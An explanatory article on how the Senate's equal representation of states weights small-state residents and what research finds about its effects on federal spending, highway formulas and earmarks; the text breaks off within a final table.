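# Policy and spending effects of equal state representation in the United States Senate

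## How the Senate gives people in small states more weight

The United States Senate is the upper chamber of Congress, the federal legislature. It has 100 members, two from each of the 50 states regardless of population, and each member has one vote. The lower chamber, the House of Representatives, divides its 435 seats among the states by population. Both chambers must pass a bill before it can become law.

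Malapportionment is political scientists' term for a distribution of seats that does not match the distribution of people. In the Senate it takes the form of equal-unit weighting, which gives every member unit (here a state) the same vote whatever its population. Large and small states settled on this rule through bargaining at the convention that drafted the Constitution in 1787. James Madison offered little theory for the rule when he defended it in *Federalist* No. 62, calling it a compromise and "the lesser evil" (Eidelson 2013, *The Majoritarian Filibuster*). It is unusually hard to undo because the Constitution forbids depriving a state of equal representation in the Senate without that state's consent.

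### Senators per million

The usual measure of over-representation is senators per million residents, or two divided by the state's population in millions. The U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) puts California's population at 39,355,309 in July 2025. The bureau's full state table, which the construction trade association AGC reprints, lists Wyoming at 588,753 and Louisiana, the 25th most populous state, at 4,618,189. Wyoming therefore has 3.40 senators per million residents, Louisiana has 0.43 and California has 0.05. A resident of Wyoming has about 67 times the Senate representation of a resident of California.

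Equal representation gives most states extra weight, though the Wyoming–California ratio gets most of the attention. If seats followed population, each pair of senators would represent about 6.8 million people. Thirty-three states have fewer people than that and so have more than their proportional share of senators, while 17 have less. Louisiana, in the middle of the population ranking, has nearly one and a half times its share. The nine largest states contain just over half the population of the 50 states and elect 18 of the 100 senators. The District of Columbia, which has more residents than either Wyoming or Vermont, and Puerto Rico, which has 3.2 million, have no senators.

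Another way to show this weight is to add up the smallest states until they have enough votes to pass or block legislation. When every senator votes, a measure needs 51 votes to pass, or 50 if the vice president breaks the tie in its favor. Most bills first need 60 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can block them.

| Votes | What they can do | Smallest possible source | Share of the 50 states' population, 2025 |
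|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Block most bills | 20 smallest states and one senator from Utah | 10.7% |
| 50 and the vice president | Win a simple-majority vote | 25 smallest states | 16.1% |
| 51 | Win a simple-majority vote without the vice president | 25 smallest states and one senator from Louisiana | 16.8% |
| 60 | End debate on most bills | 30 smallest states | 24.1% |

These figures are limits and don't describe typical coalitions. People arguing about the Senate have long cited the figure for a blocking minority. Bondurant (2011), in *The Senate Filibuster*, calculated from the 2010 census that the 21 smallest states held 11.3 percent of the population, and the same 21 states held 11.2 percent in 2025. But these states do not vote together. They include Wyoming, Idaho and the Dakotas as well as Vermont, Delaware, Rhode Island and Hawaii. When the Senate passed the big tax and spending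 law in 2025, both of Wyoming's senators voted yes and both of Delaware's voted no (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress*, 2025). By Eidelson's count, the senators who blocked measures between 1991 and 2010 represented 45 percent of the country on average.

Critics of the Senate less often mention that a blocking minority of 41 senators could also come from the largest states and represent about 77 percent of the population. A blocking minority could therefore represent anywhere from a tenth to three-quarters of the country, and the 60-vote rule by itself helps whoever holds 41 seats, whether they come from large states or small ones. But 40 senators from the 20 largest states, representing 76 percent of the population, could still lose a vote to end debate by 60 to 40.

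### Counting the people behind a vote

The standard measure of how many people each side of a Senate vote represents is called population represented. It credits each senator with half of their state's population, so a state's whole population counts for one side if its senators vote together and is divided equally between the sides if they disagree (a split delegation).

Take an imaginary country of four states and 20 million people, voting on one bill.

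| State | Population | Its two senators | Credited to yes | Credited to no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | Both no | 0 | 10 million |
| B | 6 million | One yes, one no | 3 million | 3 million |
| C | 3 million | Both yes | 3 million | 0 |
| D | 1 million | Both yes | 1 million | 0 |
| Total | 20 million | 5 yes, 3 no | 7 million (35%) | 13 million (65%) |

The bill passes by five votes to three, and the winning senators represent 35 percent of the people. Real delegations also split this way. Pennsylvania's senators took opposite sides on the 2025 law, as did Wisconsin's, so each side of that vote counts as representing about 6.5 million Pennsylvanians. Ending debate requires a fixed 60 votes, which means that being absent has the same effect as voting no, so Eidelson counts absent senators' populations with the opponents on those votes.

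The measure leaves out everyone who opposed their own senator. Drutman (2024) acknowledges this about his own charts in *Wither the Senate?*, noting that even in the most lopsided states, a quarter to a third of residents support the party that lost. This omission can matter a lot. Suppose that 45 percent of residents in State A want the bill and 55 percent oppose it, that State B is evenly divided, and that 80 percent of residents in States C and D want it. Then 10.7 million of the 20 million residents want the bill, so it has majority support even though the senators who passed it "represent" only 35 percent of residents.

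Eidelson considered and rejected two alternatives. The first was to count only the votes that each senator received. He replies that a senator also represents the people who voted for someone else, and that those people are not in the same position as residents of a state with an empty seat. The second was to use opinion polls on each bill, but most bills have no such polls. Where polls exist, a gap between them and the Senate might come from having representatives at all, rather than from how seats are distributed. These objections seem right as far as they go, but the measure he is left with answers a fairly narrow question. It shows which side would have won if each senator's vote had carried the weight of half the state's population, and does not estimate what Americans wanted.

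### How votes become influence

The House and Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Small-state senators therefore cannot legislate on their own, even if they all agree. But they can refuse to support a bill, and a House majority that wants it to become law may have to change it to get the Senate's agreement. Small states should find it easier to stop a bill, or to add something to one that is going to pass anyway, than to pass a program that House members from more populous states dislike.

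A filibuster is the blocking of a Senate vote by a minority that refuses to end debate, and cloture is the vote that ends it. *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, a guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff, describes the procedure. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the vote usually comes on the second day of session after that, and three-fifths of all senators (normally 60) must vote yes. If they do, the Senate can still spend up to 30 more hours on the matter. Most bills can face a filibuster twice, once on the motion to take up the bill and again on the bill itself. Long speeches are now rare because, since the early 1970s, the Senate has been able to set a blocked bill aside and carry on with other business, which made blocking easier. Much of the filibuster's effect doesn't appear in roll-call votes, because leaders don't bring up bills they expect to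 lose, and sponsors accept changes they dislike to avoid a filibuster.

The 60-vote threshold comes from a Senate rule, not the Constitution. The Senate adopted its cloture rule in 1917, with a two-thirds threshold, and moved to three-fifths in 1975. A simple majority can get around the written rule by voting for a new interpretation of it. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, but Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, describes a party divided over reform. Republican Vice President Vance would break any tie, so reformers need 51 votes and can lose only five Democrats. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) lists four members of the caucus who publicly oppose abolishing the filibuster. More limited changes appear to have broader support.

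Budget reconciliation, a procedure created by the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, lets certain tax and spending bills pass the Senate by simple majority. The House and Senate first adopt a budget resolution that instructs named committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by stated amounts. The committees write the changes, and the Senate may debate the resulting bill for only 20 hours, so supporters don't need the 60 votes usually required to end debate. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that has no budgetary effect, or whose budgetary effect is incidental to some other purpose. If the presiding officer upholds the objection, the Senate needs 60 votes to keep the provision. The bill also can't change Social Security's retirement, survivor or disability benefits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026), Congress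 had considered 29 reconciliation bills since 1980 and enacted 24. In June 2026, the Senate used the procedure to pass a $70 billion immigration enforcement package by 52 votes to 47, according to ABC News' *Senate approves $70 billion immigration enforcement bill* (2026).

**Confirming judges.** The president nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms them by majority vote. The House, the only chamber with seats allotted by population, has no role. Opponents could filibuster any judicial nominee until 2013, when the Senate reinterpreted its rule to let a simple majority end debate on every nomination except those to the Supreme Court. It extended the change to the Supreme Court in April 2017 (Congressional Research Service, *Senate Consideration of Presidential Nominations*, 2025). Eidelson, writing just before the 2013 change, described the filibuster as the only way senators who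 represented most Americans but held a minority of seats could deny a judge life tenure. Such senators can no longer use it to block a judge. Judges may serve for life, so a confirmation can have effects long after the senators who voted for it have left.

### More weight, different outcomes, and cause

Wyoming has 67 times California's Senate representation per resident, a figure found by dividing each state's two senators by its population. This shows that people in small states have more weight, but not that they get different outcomes, such as more federal dollars per resident or laws closer to their views. Those outcomes have to be measured separately. Establishing whether the extra weight causes any difference in outcomes is much harder than calculating the weight or measuring the difference.

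Small states differ from large ones in ways that have nothing to do with the Senate. Many are thinly populated, with a lot of road per person, and a state agency has some fixed costs whether it serves half a million people or 40 million. Even a legislature with perfectly proportional seats might well send these states more money per person. Ranking states by dollars received is therefore not enough to show that Senate representation is responsible. Researchers could instead study a change in representation while the states themselves stay much the same, or compare spending in programs where senators have room to bargain and programs where they don't.

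Anyone can recount a Senate roll call by population, and if the result flips, the equal weighting of states decided that vote on that text. The recount doesn't show what law the country would otherwise have had, because it holds everything else fixed. A Senate with seats by population would have different members and probably different leaders, and they would have brought different bills to the floor.

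Weight also can't change anything unless it lines up with a disagreement. For a roll call, this is an identity. Let *s* be the fraction of a state's senators voting yes (0, ½ or 1), and let *r* be the state's population divided by the average state's population. Then:

population share behind yes = Senate share voting yes + covariance of *r* and *s* across states

The covariance is positive when larger states tend to vote yes, negative when smaller states do, and zero when size and vote are unrelated. In the four-state example it is −27.5 percentage points, so a Senate share of 62.5 percent corresponds to a population share of 35 percent. If it had been zero, the two shares would have been identical, and the extra weight given to small states would not have changed the outcome. Likewise, when residents of small and large states divide in the same proportions on an issue, giving some residents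 67 times the weight of others does not change the overall split. Consistent with this, Drutman finds in his history of the Senate that the tilt toward small states has stayed fairly constant for much of the country's history, while its effect on the parties has changed.

Spending differs from other policy questions because states have competing interests even when their residents have the same preferences. Residents of Wyoming and California may have identical tastes in highways, but each group would still like the next highway dollar to go to its own state. A small state's support also costs less to win. Someone assembling a majority who offers a state $100 per resident will spend about $59 million in Wyoming and $3.9 billion in California, though each state has two votes.

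## Total federal spending by state, 1972 to 2002

In 2001, direct federal spending was about $7,200 per resident in Wyoming and $5,600 in California, according to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Overrepresentation of small states/provinces, and the USA Today effect* (2004). Gelman and his co-workers found the same pattern in Canada, Mexico, Japan, Argentina and Thailand, where less populous provinces had more legislators and more money per person. He considered the extra money unsurprising given the extra representation, but he also named rural land as a possible cause. Researchers have disagreed since the 1990s about how much of the gap to attribute to the Senate.

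### Evidence for a small-state advantage

In *Slicing the Federal Government Net Spending Pie*, Atlas, Gilligan and colleagues (1995) used biennial data from 1972 to 1990 and found that states with more senators and House members per resident also received more federal spending per resident, with a large estimated effect. Larcinese, Rizzo and Testa (2013), who dispute the finding in *Why Do Small States Receive More Federal Money?*, cite two of the study's estimates. In 1990, the difference in representation gave Wyoming $1,148 more per person than California, about a third of federal spending in Wyoming. California would have received $25 billion more if its number of senators had been proportional to its population.

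The $1,148 gap per person between Wyoming (454,000 people in 1990) and California (29.8 million) is equivalent to a lump sum of roughly $530 million for each state. Every state has two senators, so a rule that pays each resident a fixed amount for each senator per million residents gives every state the same total, which a small state divides among fewer people. That total is large for Wyoming, but the payments to all 50 states come to $26 billion, around 2 percent of federal outlays that year. If Congress had divided the same $26 billion by population, California's share would have risen from $0.5 billion to about $3.2 billion, which makes the $25 billion gain hard to believe. A gain that large would require a much steeper relationship among the large states than a straight line on senators per million allows.

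Hoover and Pecorino (2005), in *The Political Determinants of Federal Expenditure at the State Level*, repeated the analysis with data for 1983 to 1999 and finer categories of spending. They expected the Senate's influence to be clearest in grants and procurement (what the government buys from contractors), and found it strongest in procurement. They confirmed the link between senators per resident and spending per resident, but found no support for the claim that extra House members also increase federal spending in a state.

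In *Representation and public policy* (1998), political scientist Frances Lee examined which kinds of program favored small states. She found that programs distributing money by place usually benefit a majority of states, often an overwhelming one. Over-represented states tended to get more per resident, most notably from what she calls nondiscretionary distributive programs, in which Congress writes the formula that divides the money and agency officials have little say over who gets what. This pattern is consistent with a bargaining explanation, since senators can bargain over the formula.

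Other studies found less support for a small-state advantage in federal spending. Levitt and Snyder, in a 1995 study that Larcinese and colleagues review, found that House districts in more populous states received more federal money. Knight found a strong small-state advantage in earmarks but not in total spending.

### Two divided by population

The economic historian John Wallis made the basic objection in 2001, in a debate about spending under the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's relief and public works programs of the 1930s. Every state has two senators, so senators per million people is correlated with anything else that is larger per person in small states, including meaningless measures such as Wallis's example, "state flags per capita."

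Fixed costs can also raise federal spending per person in small states. Suppose that every state needs $50 million of federal offices, regardless of population. In 1990 that would have been $110 for each resident of Wyoming and under $2 for each Californian, and in a regression on senators per million residents, the whole difference would appear to be an effect of the Senate. Wallis thought economies of scale explained much of the New Deal money that went to western states with few people and a lot of land. Bateman and Taylor, who also studied the New Deal, doubted that politics could explain a gap as wide as the one between Nevada, at about $1,500 per person, and Connecticut, at $237, even after controlling for unemployment and other measures of need.

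Courts changed representation in state legislatures during the 1960s while the population stayed much the same. Nothing similar has happened to the Senate, so the research has had to rely on changes in population.

### Comparing states with each other, and with themselves

Larcinese and colleagues studied yearly federal spending per resident, in 1983 dollars, in the 48 contiguous states from 1978 to 2002. They first compared states and did not find an effect of senators per million residents on spending. Senators per million alone accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the variation. When they controlled for the previous year's spending, total population, income, unemployment, and the shares of elderly people and schoolchildren, with a separate adjustment for each year, one more senator per million was associated with about $5 more per resident, which was not statistically distinguishable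 from zero.

Adding state fixed effects raised the estimate from $5 to $345 and made it highly statistically significant. Fixed effects give each state its own baseline, so the regression uses only each state's movements around its own average and ignores lasting differences between states, such as that between Wyoming and California. Researchers usually add them to control for permanent differences that nobody has measured, such as terrain.

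The estimate is too large to describe real differences between states. The equation includes the previous year's spending, so any effect builds up over time. Given the average populations of Wyoming and California, the long-run estimates for senators and population imply that Wyoming should have received about $6,600 more per resident than California, but no state in the sample averaged more than $4,600 per resident in total.

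The breakdown by type of spending was odd too. With fixed effects, senators per million had a significant effect on grants, federal salaries and direct payments to individuals, but not on defense. Direct payments are mostly entitlements such as Social Security, which go to anyone who meets the legal conditions. A senator from Vermont can't get Vermonters a higher pension than other people with the same work history. Defense, where politicians can at least fight over the location of a base, is where one would look for influence first. (Atlas and colleagues had found an effect on defense. Larcinese and colleagues could find it too if they stopped their data in 1990, but it disappeared in the full period.)

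### Budgets that lag behind people

Their explanation is that fixed effects give each state its own baseline, so senators per million residents changes only when a state's population changes. A growing state loses senators per million. It will also lose federal money per resident if budgets adjust slowly to population growth, and the regression can't separate this lag from an effect of representation.

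Suppose a hypothetical program pays $3,000 per resident but uses population counts that are four years old. One small state and one large state each double in population over 20 years at a steady rate, while a third state doesn't grow.

| State | Population at start | Population after 20 years | Population the program counts | Money per actual resident | Senators per million, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
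| Small, growing | 1 million | 2 million | 1.74 million | $2,612 | 2.00, 1.00 |
| Large, growing | 20 million | 40 million | 34.8 million | $2,612 | 0.10, 0.05 |
| Small, static | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | $3,000 | 2.00, 2.00 |

Both growing states lose $388 per resident, or 13 percent, regardless of their size and without any action by senators. But spending per resident and senators per million residents fall together in both states, so a regression with fixed effects would attribute the drop in spending to the loss of representation.

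A four-year lag is realistic. In 2008 Georgia's governor complained to Congress that the formula for children's health insurance used population figures from 2002 to 2004 for his state's 2007 budget. Many formulas also contain a hold-harmless provision, which guarantees a state some percentage of what it received before, and others cap how fast a state's grant can rise. Even without such rules, each year's budget mostly starts from the previous year's.

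Larcinese and colleagues separated population growth from population size by adding an index of each state's population, with 1978 set at 100. A state whose population doubled after 1978 has an index of 200, whether it started with one million people or 20 million. This worked because both fast-growing and slow-growing states varied in size. Nevada, Arizona and Florida grew fastest, with average populations of 1.2 million, 3.7 million and 12.7 million, and the slow growers included both New York and North Dakota.

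Adding the index to the equation cut the coefficient on senators per million by about half and left it significant only at the 10 percent level. The five fastest-growing states lost between 1.3 and 5 percent of their federal spending because of their population growth. Nevada, whose population tripled, lost the most, at about $166 per resident a year, even though it was over-represented in the Senate throughout. If California had grown only as much as Wyoming since 1978, it would have received about $58 more per person in 1990, an increase of less than 2 percent.

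Senators per million people also no longer had a significant effect on direct payments, grants or salaries, which removed the puzzle about entitlements. The remaining small-state advantage was mostly in defense spending. When Larcinese and colleagues excluded defense from the total, state size no longer had a significant effect, and the effect of growth became stronger.

About two-thirds of the federal aid in Larcinese and colleagues' data was formula grants, which the law divides among states by a fixed rule. Before they allowed for growth, the small-state advantage appeared in formula grants but not in other grants, much as Lee's work would suggest. After they allowed for growth, it disappeared in formula grants as well. Lee attributes the advantage to the need to win small states' votes, while Larcinese and colleagues attribute most of it to lag.

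I don't think these explanations are as separate as that makes them sound.

Legislation causes some of the lag between population change and federal spending. When Congress reformed Title I, the main federal program for schools with poor pupils, it replaced census figures updated every ten years with estimates updated every two, which should have moved money toward growing states. Senators from shrinking and slow-growing states then secured a 100 percent hold-harmless provision, which largely canceled the change. This Senate bargain benefited large states such as Pennsylvania as well as small ones.

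Douglas and Reed (2016), in *A Replication of “The Political Determinants of Federal Expenditure at the State Level”*, applied the growth argument to Hoover and Pecorino's data. After reproducing the original results, they added population growth to the model and clustered the standard errors by state, because the 17 yearly figures from a state such as Wyoming are not independent of one another. With these changes, the results no longer supported the small-state effect. They concluded that the evidence for the effect is insufficient, which is a weaker claim than that the effect doesn't exist.

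### What fixed effects can hide

Larcinese and colleagues raise a good reply to this in a footnote. Fixed effects use only changes within each state, so they can't detect an advantage that stays constant. Wyoming, for example, has been over-represented since it became a state in 1890. If its senators have brought home an extra $500 per resident every year since, that money is part of Wyoming's baseline, and fixed effects remove it before the analysis starts.

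A regression that leaves out senators per million partly tests for a lasting Senate effect, which the state baselines should then contain. Larger states tended to have higher baselines. This is weaker evidence against a Senate effect than it looks, because the equation as written still includes population. If growing states lose money per person, the estimated effect of population is negative, and a state as big as California needs a high baseline for the equation to match what it actually received.

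The comparison across states without fixed effects avoids this problem but is imprecise. The margin of error around the simplest estimate includes a Wyoming advantage over California of up to about $600 per resident in 1983 dollars. The $1,148 figure from Atlas and colleagues is roughly $875 in the same dollars, so it looks too high, but an advantage half that size could easily exist. The fixed-effects estimate falls by half with the growth index included, but it is still implausible. The same long-run arithmetic puts Wyoming about $3,600 per resident ahead of California, which is more than the median state's total federal spending per resident.

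An early draft, *Do Small States Get More Federal Monies?* (2009), said previous studies had "grossly" overestimated the effect. The published paper is more careful and accepts that small states have some advantage in total spending. It treats the estimate as an upper limit on the Senate's effect because the estimate also reflects economies of scale, and that interpretation seems right.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a modest effect. Bills that raise revenue must start in the House, and by custom spending bills do too, which gives the House proposal power, the ability to draft the bill on which others vote. In a 2003 model by Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ting, an upper chamber with unequal representation doesn't generally distort spending if the lower chamber makes the proposals. One exception in the model is a supermajority rule, which the Senate has for most bills.

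### Land, bases and presidents

The federal government owns nearly half of Wyoming and pays people to manage that land, which brings money into the state however many senators it has. The defense result has a similar problem, because missile fields and bombing ranges need space, and the Air Force keeps its land-based nuclear missiles in and around Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. Senators may well fight to keep those bases, but these states were sparsely populated before the bases were built.

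Presidents also influence how much federal money states get. In January 1970, Richard Nixon told an aide that he wanted six states, most of whose senators were Democrats, to get less than before. *All the President's Senators* (Christenson, Kriner and Reeves, 2017) argues that such favoritism was not limited to Nixon. It analyzes over $8.5 trillion of federal grants from 1984 to 2008 and finds that states got more when their senators belonged to the president's party. Grants also appeared to shift toward states that had recently elected such senators, which is harder to explain by geography.

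Presidential favor could be mistaken for a small-state advantage if small states happened to elect more of the president's allies during the years under study. Such favor also suggests that having senators allied with the president brings a state more money, but this benefit depends on party and can disappear at the next election, whereas equal representation is permanent. An earlier paper, *Allocating the U.S. Federal Budget to the States* (Larcinese, Rizzo and Testa, 2006), found that states which had voted heavily for the president received more between 1982 and 2000, while swing states did not. *Party Polarization, Political Alignment, and Federal Grant Spending at the State Level* (Hankins, Hoover and Pecorino, 2017) describes the wider evidence on party favoritism as mixed.

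### Spending and taxes by state today

In recent figures, federal spending per resident does not closely follow state population. Alaska received the most in fiscal 2025, at $27,670 per resident, followed by Virginia at $26,566 and Connecticut at $23,743, according to *Map reveals States paying billions more to Washington than they get back* (Marsden, 2026). Alaska has the third-smallest population of any state, Virginia has the twelfth-largest, and Connecticut is in the middle. California, with 11.5 percent of the population, received 10.9 percent of the money, about 5 percent less than an equal share per person, and paid 14.5 percent of the taxes. The complaint that California subsidizes other states is therefore mainly about the taxes its residents and businesses pay, which depend on income.

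*Giving or Getting?* (Holland and Schumacher, 2025) calculates each state's balance with the federal government, meaning the spending it receives minus the taxes it pays. The table shows the average yearly balance per person from 2015 to 2023, excluding pandemic aid, for the five smallest and five largest states. Population figures are from the 2020 census.

| State | Senators per million | Average yearly balance | Balance per resident |
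|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | 3.47 | $1.0 billion | $1,740 |
| Vermont | 3.11 | $2.4 billion | $3,810 |
| Alaska | 2.73 | $6.4 billion | $8,750 |
| North Dakota | 2.57 | $1.1 billion | $1,410 |
| South Dakota | 2.26 | $2.2 billion | $2,450 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.15 | $37.3 billion | $2,870 |
| New York | 0.10 | −$23.1 billion | −$1,140 |
| Florida | 0.09 | $41.1 billion | $1,910 |
| Texas | 0.07 | $37.3 billion | $1,280 |
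| California | 0.05 | −$29.0 billion | −$730 |

The small states have better balances of payments with the federal government on average, but Wyoming's is worse than Florida's and Pennsylvania's. New York and California pay more in federal taxes than they receive in federal spending, largely because they have many high earners. *New York's Balance of Payments with the Federal Government* (2026), the newest edition of the Rockefeller Institute of Government's report, puts New York's deficit at $18.6 billion for fiscal 2024.

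These balances depend heavily on the method used to assign money to states. Holland and Schumacher count only three states that paid in more than they received in 2023. USAFacts' *Which states contribute the most and least to federal revenue?* (2025), using a different method, counts 19 for 2024. One of the largest net payers per resident in the USAFacts count is Nebraska, a small state where business taxes per person were about six times the national average.

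According to both sources, Social Security and Medicare money goes to states with many old people, Medicaid and food stamp money to states with many poor people, and salaries and contracts to states with military bases and federal offices. Social Security cost $1.5 trillion in 2024, out of total federal spending of $6.8 trillion. When a retiree moves from California to Wyoming, their Social Security benefits become federal spending in Wyoming.

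The Senate's influence is therefore hard to detect in total spending. USAFacts puts federal transportation money for states and local governments at $95.5 billion in 2024, about $280 per American. Even if small-state senators doubled that amount for their residents, total federal spending per resident in their states would rise by only about 2 percent, far less than the ordinary differences between states.

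## Highway funds and earmarks

The Senate's influence is easier to study in highway funding than in total spending, where researchers still disagree about how much of small states' apparent advantage comes from funding adjusting slowly to population growth. Congress decides which states get highway money, and the House and Senate often write competing versions of the same bill. A state's road needs are the same whichever chamber writes the bill, so a gap between the two versions in that state's funding is evidence of a difference between the chambers.

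### Why a small state's vote is cheap

Taxpayers in every state pay for a federal highway bill, even if their state gets nothing from it. Anyone assembling a majority therefore has to offer a state's senators at least as much money as the state's residents pay. Lee (2000) points out in *Senate Representation and Coalition Building in Distributive Politics* that every senator's vote counts equally toward a majority, but small-state votes have a lower "price."

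In a simplified example, five states with a combined 40 million people and one vote each divide a $4 billion program that costs every resident $100 in taxes. One state drafts the bill and needs two others to pass it. A state votes yes if it gets back at least $100 per resident, and no state gets anything if the bill fails. If State B drafts the bill, State A's vote would cost $2 billion and State E's would cost $200 million, so B buys the votes of D and E for a total of $500 million and keeps $3.5 billion. Any other state drafting the bill would also choose the two cheapest partners.

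| State | Population | Cost of its vote | Average per resident if each state is equally likely to draft | Average per resident if the chance of drafting follows population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 million | $2 billion | $35 | $88 |
| B | 10 million | $1 billion | $70 | $88 |
| C | 5 million | $500 million | $180 | $100 |
| D | 3 million | $300 million | $300 | $175 |
| E | 2 million | $200 million | $400 | $175 |

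Only $80 of State E's $400 comes from being a cheap partner. E is in almost every coalition because it is cheap to include, but a partner only breaks even. The other $320 comes from proposal power, because E drafts proposals as often as State A does and splits the gain among a tenth as many people. In the real Senate, committees do most of the drafting. If small and large states are equally likely to have a senator on a committee, small states have far more committee seats per resident.

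Montana senator Max Baucus credited himself with raising the state's highway money in 1998 from an average of $162 million a year to $260 million, about $110 more per resident.

### What changes when the House drafts

The five-state example has only one chamber. In their 2003 model, Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ting added a second chamber with seats based on population. Money goes to House districts of equal size. A House member picked at random proposes how to divide it, and both chambers vote on the proposal without amendments. If it fails, another member makes a proposal. House members want money for their own districts, while senators follow the median district in their state, so a proposer can win a senator's vote by satisfying just over half of the state's districts. Members accept any offer at least as good as what they expect to get by waiting.

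Under these assumptions, districts in small and large states can expect the same amount of money. The proposer must satisfy half of the country's districts to win the House, and can choose them so that they also secure a Senate majority. Small-state senators therefore have no extra bargaining power. If small-state districts received more on average, their House members could hold out for more money, and proposers would replace them with large-state districts that would accept less.

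The result changes if the Senate drafts the bill, because small states then get more turns at drafting per resident. It can also change if the Senate needs a supermajority, since a bill that benefits half of the House districts may no longer win the votes of senators from enough states, or if the money comes in amounts too large to target at single districts. Highway bills have all these features to some degree. The Senate writes its own version, opponents can filibuster it, and most of the money goes to whole states by formula. The model therefore gives a reason to expect a small-state advantage in highway money even if there is little or none in bills that the House drafts.

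### Highway formulas from 1956 to 1998

Lee (2001), in *Different Constituencies, Different Priorities*, compared the House and Senate versions of every major highway law from 1956 to 1998. Congress reconsidered the formulas for dividing highway funds among the states ten times in those years, and the chambers disagreed every time. The House wanted to base them on factors such as miles driven and fuel burned, which correlate with population. The Senate preferred land area, miles of road or each state's past share, and usually defended a guaranteed minimum for small states. Lee published a later version of the study as *Bicameralism and Geographic Politics* (2004).

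For six of these laws, Lee could work out which states and House districts would do better under each chamber's formula.

| Year | Program | States better off under the Senate formula | House districts better off under the Senate formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Interstate construction | 30 | 253 |
| 1978 | Interstate maintenance | 26 | 96 |
| 1982 | Primary roads | 27 | 115 |
| 1987 | Interstate maintenance | 28 | 103 |
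| 1991 | Surface transportation | 27 | 146 |
| 1998 | Surface transportation | 25 | 115 |

After 1956, the Senate formula helped at least half of the states but never more than about a third of House districts. In 1982, it would have raised the smallest state share of the money to 0.51 percent, from 0.20 percent under the House formula, and reduced the largest from 8.48 percent to 6.95 percent. The smallest share would have more than doubled while the largest fell by less than a fifth, which illustrates how little money it can take to win a small state's vote.

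The Senate's position became law unchanged in six of the ten disputes, and the House's never did. Of the four compromises, two were closer to the Senate's position, one, in 1956, was closer to the House's, and one was midway between them. If the chambers had cared equally about the formulas, more of the disputes should have ended near the midpoint.

Lee argues that senators cared more than House members about how much each state received, because senators can take credit for money that goes to their whole state. The median House member shares a state with 12 others and can't be sure that the state government will spend any of the state's money in their district, so House members put more effort into earmarks. The 1998 highway law included 1,506 special projects, but the Senate insisted that the money for them come out of each state's regular allocation, and moved $2.35 billion from the House's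 projects to its own priorities.

Equal representation explains why the Senate's formula favored small states, but a good part of the Senate's success in getting it enacted may be due to statewide elections. Senators elected statewide would probably fight harder than House members over state formulas even if California had 12 senators and Wyoming had one.

The Senate also often defended existing law. In 1985 and 1987 it wanted to keep the existing maintenance formula, and in 1991 it wanted to give each state its average share from the previous five years. Such rules help any slow-growing state, large or small, so it is still hard to separate the effect of a state's size from the effect of its growth.

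Lee's 2000 article looked more closely at Senate bargaining over the 1991 and 1997–98 highway laws. She found that coalition builders sought out senators whose support cost less, and that the results were closer to what small-state senators wanted than to what large-state senators did.

### Earmarks added by each chamber

Knight (2004), in *Legislative Representation, Bargaining Power, and the Distribution of Federal Funds*, ran a similar comparison on earmarks. He used a list of 37,336 projects in the spending bills for fiscal years 1995 to 2003, compiled by Citizens Against Government Waste, a group that campaigns against earmarks. For most projects, the list records whether the House or the Senate added the money.

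Knight reports his results as elasticities, meaning the percentage increase in spending per resident that goes with a 1 percent increase in senators per resident. An elasticity of 1 means that states get about the same total whatever their size. The elasticity was 0.05 for total federal spending, 0.54 for all earmarks, and 0.95 for earmarks that the Senate added.

These figures compare states with each other, so they could reflect other differences between small and large states. To address this, Knight compared House and Senate earmarks within the same state and found an elasticity of 1.04. Like Larcinese and colleagues, he gave each state its own baseline, but he compared the two chambers rather than different years. A state's terrain and growth rate are the same for both chambers, so neither can easily explain the difference between House and Senate earmarks.

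The comparison assumes that the chambers choose their projects independently. Wyoming's one House member and two senators all represent the same people, so they might agree that the senators will request the money. Senate earmarks would then favor Wyoming more than the combined total does. Knight checked one bill, for military construction in 2003, and found that more than 80 percent of the projects in the House and Senate versions stayed in the final one. This suggests that Congress mostly merged the two lists, but it doesn't rule out an agreement beforehand. The 0.54 for all earmarks doesn't depend on which chamber requested each project, and it is still about ten times the figure for total spending.

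Knight then estimated how much of the small-state advantage came from each mechanism. Proposal power, measured by seats on the appropriations subcommittees that write the spending bills, accounted for 43 percent. Cheap votes accounted for another 43 percent, leaving 14 percent unexplained. On these estimates, assigning the Senate's appropriations seats by population would cut the advantage by 43 percent.

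The evidence is stronger for proposal power than for cheap votes. States with a subcommittee seat got significantly more money, and the effect shrank only modestly when Knight allowed for senators joining the subcommittees that mattered most to their states. The cheap-vote estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level. Small states also weren't significantly more likely to be in the winning coalition once he accounted for taxes and the size of their delegations, although the simple cheap-vote explanation implies they should be.

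Knight also argues that the small-state advantage is inefficient. If everyone in a state can use a project without limiting anyone else's use, a dollar spent in a large state benefits more people. A planner who counted every resident equally would then spend more per person in large states, the reverse of what the Senate does. Knight shows which way spending is distorted but doesn't estimate the loss in dollars.

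This part of Knight's paper is less convincing than the rest, because some projects mainly benefit people nearby. A new runway in Fresno, for example, does little for people in San Diego. Knight acknowledges this but argues that large states are also more densely populated, so even a local project there will usually have more users. However, his estimate of how far residents share a project fell outside the range his model allows. Taken literally, the estimate means that a project gets better as more people use it.

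### The 2005 highway law

The 2005 highway law contained thousands of earmarks. Hauk and Wacziarg (2007), in *Small States, Big Pork*, compared the version the House passed that March with the one that a conference committee of members from both chambers later agreed on. They found that the earmarks greatly favored small states, and concluded that the evidence strongly supported theories that attribute this to malapportionment.

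*H.R. 3 Earmarks*, a state-by-state table of the projects, makes the pattern easy to see without a regression. It gives the final amounts and the change from the House version.

| State | Population, 2000 | Earmarks per resident, House version | Earmarks per resident, final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | 0.5 million | $32 | $275 |
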